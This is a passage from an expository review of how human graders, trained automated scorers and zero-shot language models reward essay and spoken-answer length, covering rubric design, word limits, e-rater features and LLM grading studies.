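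Pace also varies for reasons other than proficiency. *Exploring the Influence of Individual Speaking Style, Cross-Linguistic Transfer of Language-Specific Fluency* (Handley, Andringa and Wang, 2024) links speed and pausing in a second language partly to personal style and partly to habits carried over from the first. Someone who speaks slowly in their first language may therefore speak slowly in English at any level of proficiency. Learners can also change their pace on purpose. Handley and Wang cite a study in which learners reported talking to automated systems as fast as they could, without attending to meaning.

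Fluency is still relevant. *Assessment of second language fluency* describes major speaking tests, including IELTS, that include it in speaking ability. The grades in Speak & Improve are based partly on what Knill and colleagues call "hesitation/extent", so graders were supposed to notice how much a learner said and how haltingly. Some correlation between word count and grade is therefore intended.

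In a read-aloud test of pronunciation, speakers read words they are given, so fluency in finding words could not justify a scorer giving clearly higher scores to longer recordings. In a set of sentences read by Japanese students, Raissi and colleagues found that pronunciation ratings correlated at −0.20 with word count and 0.13 with speaking rate.

### Noise, accent and transcription errors

The software that produces all these measures makes mistakes. It can count a television in the background as speech, which adds to the speaking time, and it can miss words when the microphone is faint. Handley and Wang removed coughs and throat-clearing from their recordings and still had to drop 11 of their 76 volunteers because of noise. Speak & Improve users recorded themselves on laptops, tablets and phones, and Knill and colleagues excluded the recordings with poor sound. Published correlations therefore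 come from fairly clean audio. A test in daily use also receives poor recordings, and unless it rejects them, its scores may depend on the microphone.

Transcription errors can raise the correlation between length and grade. Uehara warns that word timings and the recogniser's confidence get worse on strongly accented speech by low-level learners. If the recogniser misses more of what weaker speakers say, their word counts are too low, and length appears to follow proficiency more closely than it does. In Speak & Improve, the recogniser's error rate correlated with the grades at about −0.2, so it made somewhat more errors with weaker speakers.

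In the evaluation set that Gao and colleagues used, the recogniser's confidence in its own transcript correlated with the human grades at 0.657, almost exactly as well as word count did. With word count held fixed, the partial correlation is about 0.54. But confidence is an imperfect measure of how clearly someone speaks, because it can also fall with an unfamiliar accent or a poor microphone. *The relationships among L2 fluency, intelligibility, comprehensibility, and accentedness*, a 2025 meta-analysis by Chau and Huensch, found that an accent alone doesn't necessarily make a speaker harder to understand. If the test is meant to measure how well people can understand the speaker, marks lost to an accent that listeners follow easily are construct-irrelevant.

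Even with a perfect transcript, an auditor has to decide what counts as a word. Knill and colleagues give the example of a learner who says "i am sti- still care about", then hesitates aloud, then says "the the environment". This is ten words if the hesitation, the broken-off word and the repetition are counted, and seven if they are not. Stumbling raises the first count, so the auditor should set the rule before counting. It also helps to transcribe by hand a sample of recordings that covers different grades, accents and devices, and to compare the word counts with the recogniser's. If the recogniser undercounts some speakers more than others, the auditor needs to correct the counts before using them to judge the scorer.

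## Writing rubrics and setting tasks so that length earns nothing by itself

Once test makers have decided which kinds of length deserve credit, they can build that decision into the task and the grading instructions. They can change the time limit, the length limit, what each grade requires, whether graders give one grade or several, and how graders train. Most studies of these choices measured how well graders agreed, and few checked whether grades then correlated less with length, so much of the case for each choice rests on reasoning rather than direct evidence.

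### Time and word limits

Extra time should weaken the link between length and grade if slow writers are running out of time before they have made their points. The evidence is mixed: length predicted scores far less well in Perelman's longer tests, but when experiments gave comparable writers more time for the same kind of task, their ranking hardly changed. Going from 30 minutes to 45 is unlikely to weaken the link much by itself.

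Longer tests may also make graders agree less. Perelman describes College Board examinations of the early twentieth century that gave students an hour, a choice of questions and a target of about 350 words, and says the readers agreed very poorly on grades. After the Second World War, test makers raised agreement by setting a single question, using a holistic rubric and giving students much less time. Perelman thinks much of the agreement on short tests comes from essay length. If he is right, graders will agree less on a test that stops rewarding length, but that would not mean the grading had got worse.

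A word limit works more directly, because it leaves less difference in length for graders to reward. In the German and Swiss essays, 82 extra words went with about 0.3 extra points. At that rate, a limit of 250 to 300 words would leave the longest essays only about 0.2 points ahead of the shortest.

The limit can lower the correlation between length and grade without changing how graders judge, so an auditor comparing a test before and after it was introduced should look at the points gained per 100 words as well as the correlation. Graders may also not adjust much to a new limit. In a study by Nikmard, graders' thinking did not differ significantly when the required number of words changed, but with only 12 students and three graders, the study could easily have missed a difference.

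A minimum length can strengthen the link between length and grade. In *Analytic Scoring of TOEFL CBT Essays* (Lee, Gentile and Kantor, 2008), an ETS study of the computer-based TOEFL, graders had to give any essay of fewer than about 90 words the lowest score on every criterion, because so short a text offers little evidence to judge. The printed rubric is slightly milder, placing such essays at level 2 of 6 for development and organization. Under the graders' rule, an 85-word essay with no mistakes gets the lowest score for grammar. A separate code for "too little text to grade" would avoid treating missing evidence as evidence of poor skill.

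Instructions can also encourage students to write more than they need to. Students in the study by Fleckenstein and colleagues read that they had 30 minutes and should "use all of this time as much as possible". A student who has finished the argument after 20 minutes may take that as a reason to keep writing. If extra length is supposed to earn nothing, the instructions should give an expected length range and say that students won't lose marks for finishing early.

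### Wording the levels of a rubric

Words like "extended", "full" and "thorough" give graders a reason to reward length, because length is the easiest sign of thoroughness. In a real rubric described by the Center for Assessment, a score of 3 originally called for a "thorough and accurate explanation" supported by two or more pieces of evidence from the reading passage. The revised version called for the required concept and two supporting details. Changes of this type improved agreement between graders by up to 30%. The researchers didn't measure whether grades followed length less closely, but the new wording does let a grader give a short answer a 3 without having to decide whether it is thorough enough.

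The same approach works for a line in an essay rubric:

Rubric writers can replace "Develops ideas at length" with "Gives a reason for the opinion and supports it with an explanation or example that makes the reason more convincing. Restating the reason does not count as support. An answer of any length can earn full marks."

This answer meets the new criterion in 22 words: "School should start later. Teenagers fall asleep late, so an early start shortens their sleep. Half my class dozes through first period." A 200-word answer that repeats in five ways that early starts are bad for teenagers would meet the old criterion but not the new one.

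The new line can't separate an essay with one good reason from an essay with three. If that difference matters, the rubric needs a higher level for a second, distinct reason, and longer essays will then tend to score higher because they contain more. Lee and colleagues' development rubric works this way. Its top level requires at least two main points, each taken through several steps, such as a reason, an explanation, an example and a conclusion. That level sets no word count, but all of those steps can't fit into 50 words. The development grade had a correlation of 0.88 with word count, the highest of any separate grade.

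Criteria based on rates avoid this problem. For grammar, the same rubric gives the top level to essays with errors in no more than a quarter of their sentences, and it treats mechanics (spelling and punctuation) the same way. A longer essay has more room for errors but also more sentences, so length alone doesn't raise the grade. These two grades had the weakest correlations with word count, at about 0.75 for grammar and between 0.60 and 0.67 for mechanics. Those correlations are still high for criteria based on rates. The 90-word rule must account for some of this, and people who can write a lot of English in half an hour also tend to write it more correctly.

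### Separate grades for separate criteria

Analytic grading could in principle confine the effect of length to the criteria where it belongs. Graders could reward a well-developed essay for its development and still give it a low grade for spelling. Lee and colleagues tested how separate such grades are in practice. They took 930 TOEFL essays, half of them on whether history and literature matter more than science and mathematics, and half on young children who spend a lot of time practising sports. Each essay already had a holistic grade, and trained graders then gave it six more. The results for the first topic were:

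| Criterion | Correlation with word count | Correlation with development grade | The same, with length held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development | 0.88 | | |
| Organization | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.39 |
| Vocabulary | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.35 |
| Sentence variety | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.29 |
| Grammar and usage | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.29 |
| Mechanics | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.24 |

The six grades correlated so highly that they seemed to measure the same thing, but most of the correlation disappeared when the researchers held length fixed. Results on the second topic were similar. Lee and colleagues conclude that the high correlations were largely due to the effect of length on all the grades. The main exception was the pair of grades for sentence variety and grammar, which still correlated at 0.67 on the first topic with length held fixed, presumably because a badly built sentence usually also contains a grammatical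 error.

The development and vocabulary grades correlated at 0.85, even though, for most of the essays, one group of graders scored development and organization and a different group scored the other four criteria. The correlation therefore can't come entirely from graders letting one overall impression influence every grade, which is a common explanation for correlated grades.

Some features of the study exaggerate the effect of length. The researchers deliberately included many very strong and very weak essays, which raises all correlations. The 90-word rule lowered all six grades for the shortest essays, roughly a tenth of the total judging from the average length and its spread. As with any partial correlation, holding length fixed also removes some real differences in skill. The figures therefore don't reveal how much of the shared variation was a reward for words alone, but they do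 show that dividing a rubric into six parts doesn't guarantee six grades unaffected by length.

The separate grades were still useful for some students. About one in eight had uneven grades, and mechanics was often the grade that differed from the rest. On the first topic, one group of 18 students averaged 131 words and scored 3.9 out of 5 on mechanics, while another group of 14 averaged 371 words and scored 2.6. The first group's average holistic grade was 2.8 out of 6 and the second's was 5.2, so the holistic grade alone would not show that the first group was better at spelling and punctuation.

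Graders may also read essays in much the same way whichever rubric they use. Barkaoui (2007), in *Rating scale impact on EFL essay marking*, asked four teachers to think aloud as they graded essays by learners of English. Their process was similar with a holistic scale and with an analytic one, which grades each criterion separately, but they agreed with each other more closely on the holistic scale. However, analytic grades had low correlations with length in the DREsS and ELLIPSE essays. Lee and colleagues suggest combining analytic grades with a strict length limit and no time pressure.

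### Training graders

Graders learn what a grade means largely from sample essays. If the high-scoring samples are all long and the low-scoring ones all short, a new grader could give the right scores by looking at length alone. Fleckenstein and colleagues report that Isaac Bejar proposed in 2011 that training include samples of varied length at every score level.

A trainer would have to search for those samples, because long essays with low scores and short essays with high scores were rare among the German and Swiss essays. A handful chosen at random for each score would probably include none. The scores on the samples also come from experienced graders, who may themselves have rewarded length, so each sample should come with a written explanation that justifies its score from the rubric.

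None of the studies here tested Bejar's proposal, and the evidence on grading experience is not encouraging. *A Comparison of Newly-Trained and Experienced Raters on a Standardized Writing Assessment* (Attali, 2016) compared 16 graders who had each scored thousands of essays with 14 people recruited online who had little or no grading experience. The newcomers trained for about half an hour. They scored 20 essays, seeing the correct score after each, and only those who came close enough to the correct scores could continue. Both groups then graded the same 100 essays, and the experienced graders' scores followed length more closely than the newcomers' did.

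The experienced graders' scores were no better than the newcomers' at predicting how the same writers did on a second essay or on a test of reading and verbal reasoning, so their stronger correlation with length had no clear benefit. Part of the difference in correlation may come from the newcomers' less consistent grading, since random error weakens a correlation with anything, including length. The other study of experience that Fleckenstein and colleagues cite had a similar result. Neither result shows that experience causes graders to reward length, but together they make it unsafe to assume that experience will stop graders from doing so.

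Attali chose the training essays to cover the range of scores, not for unusual lengths. To test Bejar's idea, researchers could train one group of graders on such essays and another on essays whose length and score are uncorrelated, then compare how closely each group's grades followed length on new essays.

### Changing the prompt of a language model

The rubric is part of a zero-shot LLM scorer's prompt, so a developer can reword a criterion and regrade the same essays within hours. Kucia and colleagues compared two kinds of prompt using five open-weight models. One gave little more than the scale and, where there were several criteria, their names. The other added the full rubric, which describes what each level requires.

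The full rubric improved holistic grading for all five models. For the best of them, Llama 3.1 70B, agreement with human grades on ASAP 2.0 rose from a QWK of 0.53 to 0.60, and its average score rose from 0.39 points below the human average to 0.05 below. The full rubric often made analytic grading worse. Agreement fell for all five models on DREsS. On ELLIPSE, which has six criteria, it fell for two models, rose for two and stayed the same for one. Llama 3.1 70B's cohesion scores on ELLIPSE dropped from 0.12 points below the human grades to 0.55 below. Kucia and colleagues suspect that long descriptions of several criteria interfere with one another. A developer could check this by having the model grade one criterion at a time.

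These models are well behind the best now available, so the exact figures may not hold for newer ones. Kucia and colleagues also report only one length correlation for the model on each set of essays and don't compare this correlation between the two prompts. A developer who removes "at length" from a prompt therefore has to measure whether the scores have changed as intended.

A 2026 conference paper, *Fairness and Consistency in AI Writing Assessment*, tested how a rubric and demographic information about the writer affect AI scores for texts by 652 adolescents about personal growth and their social and emotional experiences. ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek-V2 scored each text out of 100 under four conditions: alone, with demographic information, with a rubric, and with both. On average, demographic information raised scores by 2.22 points and the rubric lowered them by 3.04. Scores with both did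 not differ significantly from scores for the text alone. The two models' scores correlated at 0.76 with only the rubric added, but at 0.38 with both.

The breakdown by group gives little support to the researchers' suggestion that the higher scores may reflect overcorrection in favour of marginalised groups. Scores rose by 1.73 points for White students and 1.75 for Hispanic students, but did not change significantly for Black or Asian students. Some of those groups may have been too small for a real change to show up, and the researchers had to invent the information about religion and social class because the original data lacked it. The experiment does show that describing the writer in the prompt can change the score given to the same text, and that difference is construct-irrelevant whichever group gains from it.

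Kucia and colleagues, however, point out that human graders adjust their expectations to a student's age, level and first language, and that a model without this information may default to the standard of an ideal native speaker, which could explain why the models graded grammar so harshly. A developer can supply the context without describing individuals by stating in every prompt that the essays come from, say, 16-year-old learners of English who had 30 minutes to write. An auditor who needs to compare groups can keep the demographic records in a separate file and match them to the scores after grading.

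### Using the rubric as evidence in an audit

A rubric is evidence of what the people responsible for a test told graders to reward, not of what the graders rewarded. Fleckenstein and colleagues note that grades correlate strongly with length even when the rubric doesn't mention it. The trainee teachers in their study had the same rubric as the ETS graders but scored long, weak essays more harshly.

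The rubric can help an auditor decide where a fault lies. If the top level requires "extended" answers, a scorer that favours long ones may be following the rubric, and the rubric is the first thing to change. If the rubric gives no credit for repetition, but repeating a paragraph raises the score, the fault lies in the grading.

The auditor should ask for the task instructions, training samples and any notes to graders along with the rubric, because any of them can contain rules about length. If there is a minimum-length rule, like the one in the TOEFL study, it helps to recalculate the correlation between length and grade without the essays under the minimum. The difference between the two correlations is a rough estimate of how much of the relation comes from the rule.

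## How scorers trained on human grades come to reward length

A trained scorer can reward length even when the rubric gives no credit for it and the graders follow the rubric perfectly. Developers train the scorer to predict human grades, and length helps predict them whenever better writers also write more. The scorer may then give a padded essay extra marks that no human grader would have given.

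### An illustration with two features

Suppose a test's graders reward only quality and never make mistakes, so an essay's grade is its quality. Good essays tend to be longer, and length correlates with the grade at 0.6 (all figures in this example are invented). The developers also have a feature meant to capture quality, perhaps a measure of vocabulary, but it correlates with the grade at only 0.7. They put this feature and the word count into a regression. The usual method, least squares, finds the two weights that minimize the total squared difference between predicted and actual grades.

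The calculation needs one more number, the correlation between the quality feature and length. If the feature's errors have nothing to do with length, this is 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. With G for the grade, F for the quality feature and L for length, the weights are:

weight on L = [r(G,L) − r(G,F) × r(F,L)] ÷ [1 − r(F,L)²] = (0.6 − 0.7 × 0.42) ÷ (1 − 0.42²) ≈ 0.37

weight on F = [r(G,F) − r(G,L) × r(F,L)] ÷ [1 − r(F,L)²] = (0.7 − 0.6 × 0.42) ÷ (1 − 0.42²) ≈ 0.54

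Both weights are in standard deviations, where a standard deviation is roughly the typical distance from the average. If the standard deviation is 1 point for grades and 100 words for length, 100 words of padding that leave the quality feature unchanged raise the score by 0.37 points, although the human graders would not have raised the grade for them.

Length gets this weight because the quality feature is an incomplete measure of quality. Among essays with the same value on that feature, the longer ones tend to be better, so adding marks for length raises the correlation between the predictions and the human grades from 0.70 to 0.78. This is what the developers wanted from the regression, and it goes wrong only on essays whose length and quality don't match. Such essays are rare in the training set but become common once students learn that padding raises their scores.

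A better quality feature leaves less for length to do:

| Quality feature's correlation with the grade | Weight on quality feature | Weight on length | Score's correlation with the grade | Score's correlation with length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.49 | 0.69 | 0.87 |
| 0.7 | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.16 | 0.91 | 0.66 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.60 |

The last column may be surprising. Human grades correlate with length at 0.6 throughout, but the scores correlate with it more strongly in every row except the last. Least squares always leaves errors that are uncorrelated with length in the training essays, because otherwise a different weight would have made the errors smaller. The scores therefore keep all of the grades' relation to length while losing some of the other differences between essays. This gives a simple rule:

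score's correlation with length = grade's correlation with length ÷ score's correlation with the grade

For the second row, this is 0.6 ÷ 0.78, or about 0.77. The less accurate the scorer, the more closely its scores follow length.

Real graders may also give some credit for length itself. The regression would then put a larger weight on length, but an auditor couldn't tell from the weight how much of it came from the graders and how much from the weakness of the quality feature. A positive weight on length therefore doesn't by itself show that the graders were biased.

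### e-rater and the features that stood in for length

ETS began using e-rater in 1999. The first version had more than 60 features, according to *Automated Essay Scoring With e-rater® V.2* (Attali and Burstein, 2006). For each essay question, a stepwise regression selected about 8 to 12 features that best predicted the grades.

Chodorow and Burstein (2004), in *Beyond Essay Length*, found that the 1999 version of e-rater explained little of the variance in human scores on TOEFL essays beyond what length could predict. A count of almost anything in an essay tends to rise with the number of words, so a regression on such counts can recover much of the information about length even when word count is not an input.

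The 2001 version predicted human scores significantly better and depended less on length. Chodorow and Burstein say this is because it relied more on topical content and on how complex and varied the vocabulary was. That fits the illustration, in which better measures of quality reduce the weight on length.

Version 2, which Attali and Burstein described in 2006, replaced the long list with the same ten features for every question. They say they took great care to make these features relatively independent of length. For grammar, usage, mechanics and style, for example, they divided the number of errors by the number of words.

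Even this correction left a small length effect. Many essays have no errors of a given kind, which makes the rates awkward to handle statistically, so the developers added 1 to every error count before dividing by essay length. A flawless 100-word essay then has a rate of 1 error per 100 words and a flawless 400-word essay has a rate of 0.25, so the longer essay appears more accurate.

Two other features depended on length much more directly. E-rater divided each essay into discourse elements, such as the thesis, main points, supporting ideas and conclusion. The organization feature compared these elements with a model five-paragraph essay with an introduction, three main points, support for each point, and a conclusion. An essay lost credit for missing elements but gained nothing from a fourth main point. The development feature was based on the average length of the elements.

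An essay's length is roughly the number of elements multiplied by their average length. In the TOEFL essays on history and literature that Lee and colleagues studied, the average essay had 208 words and the elements averaged about 43 words, so a typical essay had around five elements. A student could raise the organization feature by adding a sixth element, usually about 43 more words, or raise the development feature by lengthening the existing five. Merging two short paragraphs might raise development and lower organization, but almost any way of raising both makes the essay longer.

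Organization and development also generally carried the most weight. In Attali and Burstein's model for seventh-grade essays, organization had 33% of the total weight and development had 20%. Perelman reports that two ETS researchers, Attali and Powers, found both features so closely related to word count that they could use word count instead.

Lee and colleagues calculated how well each e-rater feature predicted the human holistic grade, with and without length held fixed. Some of the results, averaged over their two essay questions, were:

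| e-rater feature | Correlation with human grade | The same, with length held fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Number of discourse elements, compared with the model essay | 0.69 | 0.11 |
| Average length of discourse elements | 0.26 | −0.14 |
| Similarity of vocabulary to top-scoring essays | 0.77 | 0.20 |
| Vocabulary level | 0.60 | 0.07 |
| Accuracy of mechanics | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Average word length | 0.13 | 0.38 |

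The organization feature predicted grades mostly because it carried information about length. The same was true of vocabulary level, which a developer might not expect to be connected with length. Average word length, by contrast, was almost unrelated to essay length, so it predicted grades better once length was controlled for. In this deliberately varied sample, length correlated with the human holistic grade at about 0.90, so controlling for it probably weakened the first two features more than it would in an ordinary set of essays.

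Length accounted for about 60% of the variance in e-rater scores in a 2010 study by Enright and Quinlan, and 85% of the variance in scores from IntelliMetric, a competing program, in a 2006 study by Jones. Barkaoui and Woodworth (2023) cite both studies in *An exploratory study of the construct measured by automated writing scores*. The percentages correspond to correlations of about 0.77 and 0.92. The essays and tests differed, so the figures don't show that one program was worse than the other.

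A list of a scorer's features and weights doesn't reliably show how much its scores depend on length. Version 2 of e-rater had no weight on word count, yet its scores followed word count closely. Attali and Burstein also point out that when a system has many correlated features, a regression may give the same feature a positive weight for one essay question and a negative weight for another.

One way scorers come to reward length is through feature weights fitted to human grades. Attali (2007), in *Construct Validity of e-rater in Scoring TOEFL Essays*, gave all of e-rater's features equal weight instead. The scores were just as reliable and had a significantly lower correlation with length. Both versions used the same features, so the difference must have come from the weights.

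### How a network picks up length without a word count

A neural network turns the response into a long set of numbers and learns during training which combinations of them predict the grade. Gao and colleagues explain that a text network can pick up length from its position encodings, which mark each word as the first, second, hundredth and so on. A transcript with a 150th word must be at least 150 words long, and the network can learn to use that information to predict the grade.

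An audio network could also learn to reward length from the share of the recording that contains speech. When most speakers fill the time limit, this share indicates how long each person talked, and a network that averages over the whole recording could easily pick it up.

Gao and colleagues cite research on shortcut learning, which found that networks rely more on features that are easy to extract, beyond how well those features predict the grade. A shortcut is an easily extracted feature that a scorer uses in place of the skill being graded. An answer's length is far easier to extract than the strength of its argument, so a network may rely on length more than the regression in the illustration would.

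### A simple network that matched the leading ones

*Countering the Influence of Essay Length in Neural Essay Scoring* (Jeon and Strube, 2021) tested whether length could explain the success of the neural scorers of the time. Many used a recurrent network, which reads an essay one word at a time and produces a set of numbers for each word. They then averaged these sets over the essay and predicted the grade from the average.

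Averaging hides some of an essay's length, because it divides a longer essay's total by more words. Jeon and Strube changed only the divisor, replacing each essay's own length with the average length of all the essays on the same question. If that average is 300 words, the result for a 200-word essay is two-thirds of what ordinary averaging would give, and the result for a 400-word essay is a third larger. The network is still not given a word count, but the size of its numbers now depends on length.

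They tried this on ASAP, the collection most researchers used to compare scorers, which contains American school essays on eight questions. (ASAP 2.0 is a different collection.) Length correlated with the human grades at 0.70 on average. The new divisor raised the simple network's average QWK from 0.736 to 0.766, level with the 0.764 of two more elaborate neural scorers. A non-neural scorer that compared essays by their character strings and vocabulary still did better, at 0.785.

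The averages make the result look clearer than it is, because about 70% of the improvement came from one of the eight questions, where QWK rose from 0.536 to 0.706. That question had the weakest correlation between length and grade. On the other seven questions, changing the divisor raised the average QWK only from about 0.764 to 0.775. The simple network still matched the elaborate ones on those seven, so the main comparison holds, but it had been close to them before the change.

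Jeon and Strube then repeated the test on TOEFL essays, where length correlated with grades at 0.59. The task was to sort the essays into low, medium and high scores. The simple network was right 64.2% of the time with the normal divisor and 64.0% with the new one, while one of the elaborate scorers reached 66.7%. Making length easier to use therefore gave no advantage. The essays were also fairly similar in length, so a network had less to learn from it.

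Changing the divisor made almost no difference to XLNet, a larger network pretrained on a great deal of general text. Its QWK on ASAP was 0.766 with the normal divisor and 0.767 with the new one. Jeon and Strube take this as a sign that such networks learn useful features of language from pretraining. XLNet's 71.9% on the TOEFL essays supports this view, since the new divisor didn't help there. But XLNet may also have been able to extract length from the ASAP essays without the new divisor, and agreement with human grades can't distinguish between these explanations.

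### Comparing content instead

The second half of Jeon and Strube's paper offers an alternative that considers the content of the essay. They divided the training essays for each question into low-, middle- and high-scoring groups and worked out how often each word occurred in each group. For a new essay, they measured how far its word frequencies were from those of each group, using a quantity called the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

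KL(p,q) = Σ p(x) × log[p(x) ÷ q(x)]

Here p(x) is the share of the group's words that are x, q(x) is the same share in the new essay, and the sum is over all words. The divergence is 0 if the word frequencies are identical and grows as they differ more. An essay whose vocabulary resembles the high-scoring group's has a small divergence from that group.

The formula uses shares rather than counts, so repeating the whole essay doesn't change the result. That is an advantage over a feature like the number of discourse elements. But length still has some effect, because a short essay can't contain many of the words in a large group of essays and so tends to look unlike all three groups.

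Adding the three divergences to the simple network raised its QWK on ASAP from 0.766 to 0.772 and its accuracy on the TOEFL essays from 64.0% to 66.9%. Replacing the recurrent network with XLNet gave 0.786 and 72.8%, the best results in the comparison on both datasets. The improvement on ASAP came mainly from two open-ended questions, where students had no reading passage to draw on.

These results show that content helps to predict grades, but not that the new scorer depends less on length. Jeon and Strube added the divergences to the version of the network with the length-sensitive divisor and judged the result by its agreement with human grades. A similar feature in e-rater gives reason for caution. It also compared an essay's vocabulary with that of top-scoring essays, though by a different formula, and in Lee and colleagues' data most of its correlation with grades disappeared when length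 was held fixed.

### Text and audio scorers for spoken English

Gao and colleagues measured length dependence directly in two networks trained on the Speak & Improve recordings. The text scorer used ModernBERT, a network that had already learned from general text, and the audio scorer used wav2vec 2.0, which had learned from speech. On the evaluation set, the correlations were:

| Correlation with | Human grades | Text scorer | Audio scorer |
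|---|---|---|---|
| Word count | 0.659 | 0.872 | 0.780 |
| Speaking time | 0.450 | not reported | 0.705 |
| Number of different words | 0.680 | 0.911 | not reported |
| Speech recogniser's confidence | 0.657 | 0.653 | 0.514 |
| Human grades | | 0.758 | 0.612 |

Both scorers' grades tracked length much more closely than the human graders' did. The training method doesn't explain this, at least for the text scorer. When the researchers trained that network to rank the answers correctly instead of minimizing squared error, its scores still had a correlation of 0.874 with word count.

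The rule from the illustration comes close to two of these figures. For the text scorer and word count, it predicts 0.659 ÷ 0.758, or 0.87, almost exactly what Gao and colleagues found. For the audio scorer and speaking time, it predicts 0.450 ÷ 0.612, or 0.74, slightly above the actual 0.705. The match is only suggestive, because the rule strictly applies to ordinary correlations in the training data, while these are rank correlations on new recordings. The rule also assumes that the scorer can make full use of the feature. It fails for the audio scorer and word count, where it predicts an impossible correlation above 1, perhaps because words are harder to count from sound than from a transcript.

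The recogniser's confidence predicted human grades as well as word count did, but the text scorer's grades followed it no more closely than the human grades did. The transcript contains the recognised words without their confidence values, so the network had no easy way to use them. A trained scorer may therefore exaggerate one feature but not another that predicts grades equally well, depending on which is easier to extract from its input.

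Gao and colleagues call the excess over the human correlations an over-reliance on length, but a higher correlation does not by itself prove a fault, because random error in the grades lowers the human figures. Their comparison with a scorer that was not trained on these grades is stronger evidence. Qwen2.5-72B, an LLM grading the same transcripts zero-shot, agreed with the human grades about as well as the text scorer did, at 0.755, but its scores correlated with word count at only 0.733. The researchers think this is because it could not learn shortcuts from the graded answers. The two models differ in size and in many other ways, so training may not explain the whole gap, but a scorer evidently did not need a correlation of 0.87 with word count to reach that level of agreement. Gao and colleagues then lowered the correlation in both networks by adding a penalty for it during training.

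## How large language models treat length when they grade from a rubric

A zero-shot LLM scorer sees no human grades, so unlike a trained scorer, it can't learn from them that longer essays tend to score higher. It might still favour length because of its general training, or because the rubric rewards development. On American school essays, LLM scores follow length much less closely than human grades do, but the results for learners' essays and spoken answers are different. Much of the gap on the school essays may come from the models' inaccuracy rather than how they treat length.

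### Eighteen models and 1,000 school essays

Rangel and Davalos drew 1,000 essays at random from ASAP 2.0, in which students in grades 6 to 10 argue a position using a source text. The 18 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, had between 21 billion and 1.6 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). Their agreement with the human grades ranged from a QWK of 0.27 to 0.60, with a median of 0.48. Model size made little difference to agreement. Gemma-4-31B reached 0.58, statistically indistinguishable from the best model, GLM-5.2, which has 24 times as many parameters.

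Human grades had a correlation of 0.73 with essay length. Among the models, the median correlation was 0.42 and the highest was 0.51. The scoring errors also varied with essay length in all 18 models. The median model scored the shortest fifth of the essays (up to 234 words) 0.52 points above the human grades and the longest fifth (478 words or more) 0.78 points below them.

The gap between the two correlations varied with the essay question:

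| Essay question | Human grades and length | Model scores and length (median) | Median QWK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car-free cities | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| Electoral College | 0.72 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Seagoing Cowboys | 0.58 | 0.33 | 0.49 |
| Facial action coding | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| Face on Mars | 0.76 | 0.44 | 0.43 |
| Exploring Venus | 0.72 | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| Driverless cars | 0.77 | 0.37 | 0.38 |

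The models agreed best with the human graders on the questions where the two correlations were closest. Rangel and Davalos take this as a sign that length explains much of the variation in agreement. The influence could also run the other way, because a model that grades a question badly will produce scores only weakly related to anything, including length. It is hard to tell which way the influence runs from only seven questions.

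### How crowded scores produce errors that follow length

The models rarely used the ends of the scale. They gave a 2, 3 or 4 in 97% of cases, compared with 85% for the human graders, and the spread of the median model's scores was 62% of the human spread. Essays that humans graded 6 averaged 4.00 from the models, and essays that humans graded 1 averaged 2.15. Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students’ essays higher than humans* reports the same pattern at university level, where two versions of ChatGPT marked 50 bioscience essays too high when they were weak and too low when they were strong.

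When a scorer crowds its scores toward the middle of the scale, its errors correlate with length even if it doesn't use length. Short essays mostly have low human grades, so the scorer rates them too high, and long essays mostly have high grades, so it rates them too low.

A rough calculation shows how much of the pattern this explains. The human grades averaged 2.94. Imagine a scorer that ranks the essays exactly as the humans did but keeps each score only 62% as far from 2.94. The shortest fifth, which averaged 1.88 from the humans, would average 2.28, an error of +0.40. This is the third row below:

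| | Shortest fifth | Longest fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Average human grade | 1.88 | 4.07 |
| Actual error of the median model | +0.52 | −0.78 |
| Error from a narrower spread alone | +0.40 | −0.43 |
| Error from a narrower spread plus random mistakes | +0.71 | −0.76 |

Narrowing the spread doesn't change a correlation, though, so this imaginary scorer's scores would still correlate with length at 0.73. Something else must have lowered the models' correlation to 0.42, possibly random mistakes. If a model's scores differ from the human grades only by mistakes unrelated to length, their correlation with length equals the human grades' correlation with length multiplied by the correlation between the model's scores and the human grades. The median model's scores correlated with the human grades at 0.53, so their expected correlation with length would be 0.73 × 0.53, or 0.39, slightly below the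 actual 0.42.

The last row of the table accounts for these mistakes as well as the narrower spread. The mistakes add to the spread of the model's scores but cancel out when averaged over a fifth of the essays, so the model's averages are only 33% (0.62 × 0.53) as far from 2.94 as the human averages are. This estimate closely matches the error on long essays but overstates the error on short ones. The calculation is approximate because it combines rank correlations and medians that may come from different models, but it suggests that the typical model followed length about as closely as one would expect from its modest agreement with human graders.

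A trained scorer that measures quality badly learns to rely on length instead, so its scores follow length more closely. A zero-shot scorer has no grades to learn this from, and its mistakes make its scores follow length less closely.

### The strongest proprietary models

Rangel and Davalos also gave the first 50 essays to four proprietary models from Anthropic. The ranges below are 95% confidence intervals, which show how much the result could vary with the choice of essays:

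| Model | QWK | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.75 | 0.59 to 0.85 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.73 | 0.61 to 0.81 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.61 | 0.41 to 0.75 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 (best open-weight model on these essays) | 0.61 | 0.42 to 0.76 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.51 | 0.28 to 0.68 |

The top two reached about the level of agreement between human graders (0.745). But with so few essays, their intervals overlap those of the best open-weight models, and another 50 essays could change the order.

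The published length correlations cover only the open-weight models. If the proprietary models make fewer mistakes, their scores probably correlate more strongly with length. If we treat Fable's QWK of 0.75 as a correlation, the same multiplication gives 0.73 × 0.75, or about 0.55. The correlation with length will probably rise when an auditor switches to a better model, and that rise alone is not evidence of a new fault.

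### Small models that run on a school's own computer

Some schools are not allowed to send students' writing to an outside company. *How Far Can Sub-3B Open Language Models Go in Zero-Shot Essay Scoring* tested four models of 0.5 to 3 billion parameters on a laptop graphics card with 8 GB of memory. The models graded 1,199 essays from the older ASAP collection, giving either one overall score or a separate score from 0 to 10 for each trait, such as organization. The researchers converted the trait scores into a grade in two ways, which made 12 combinations of model and method.

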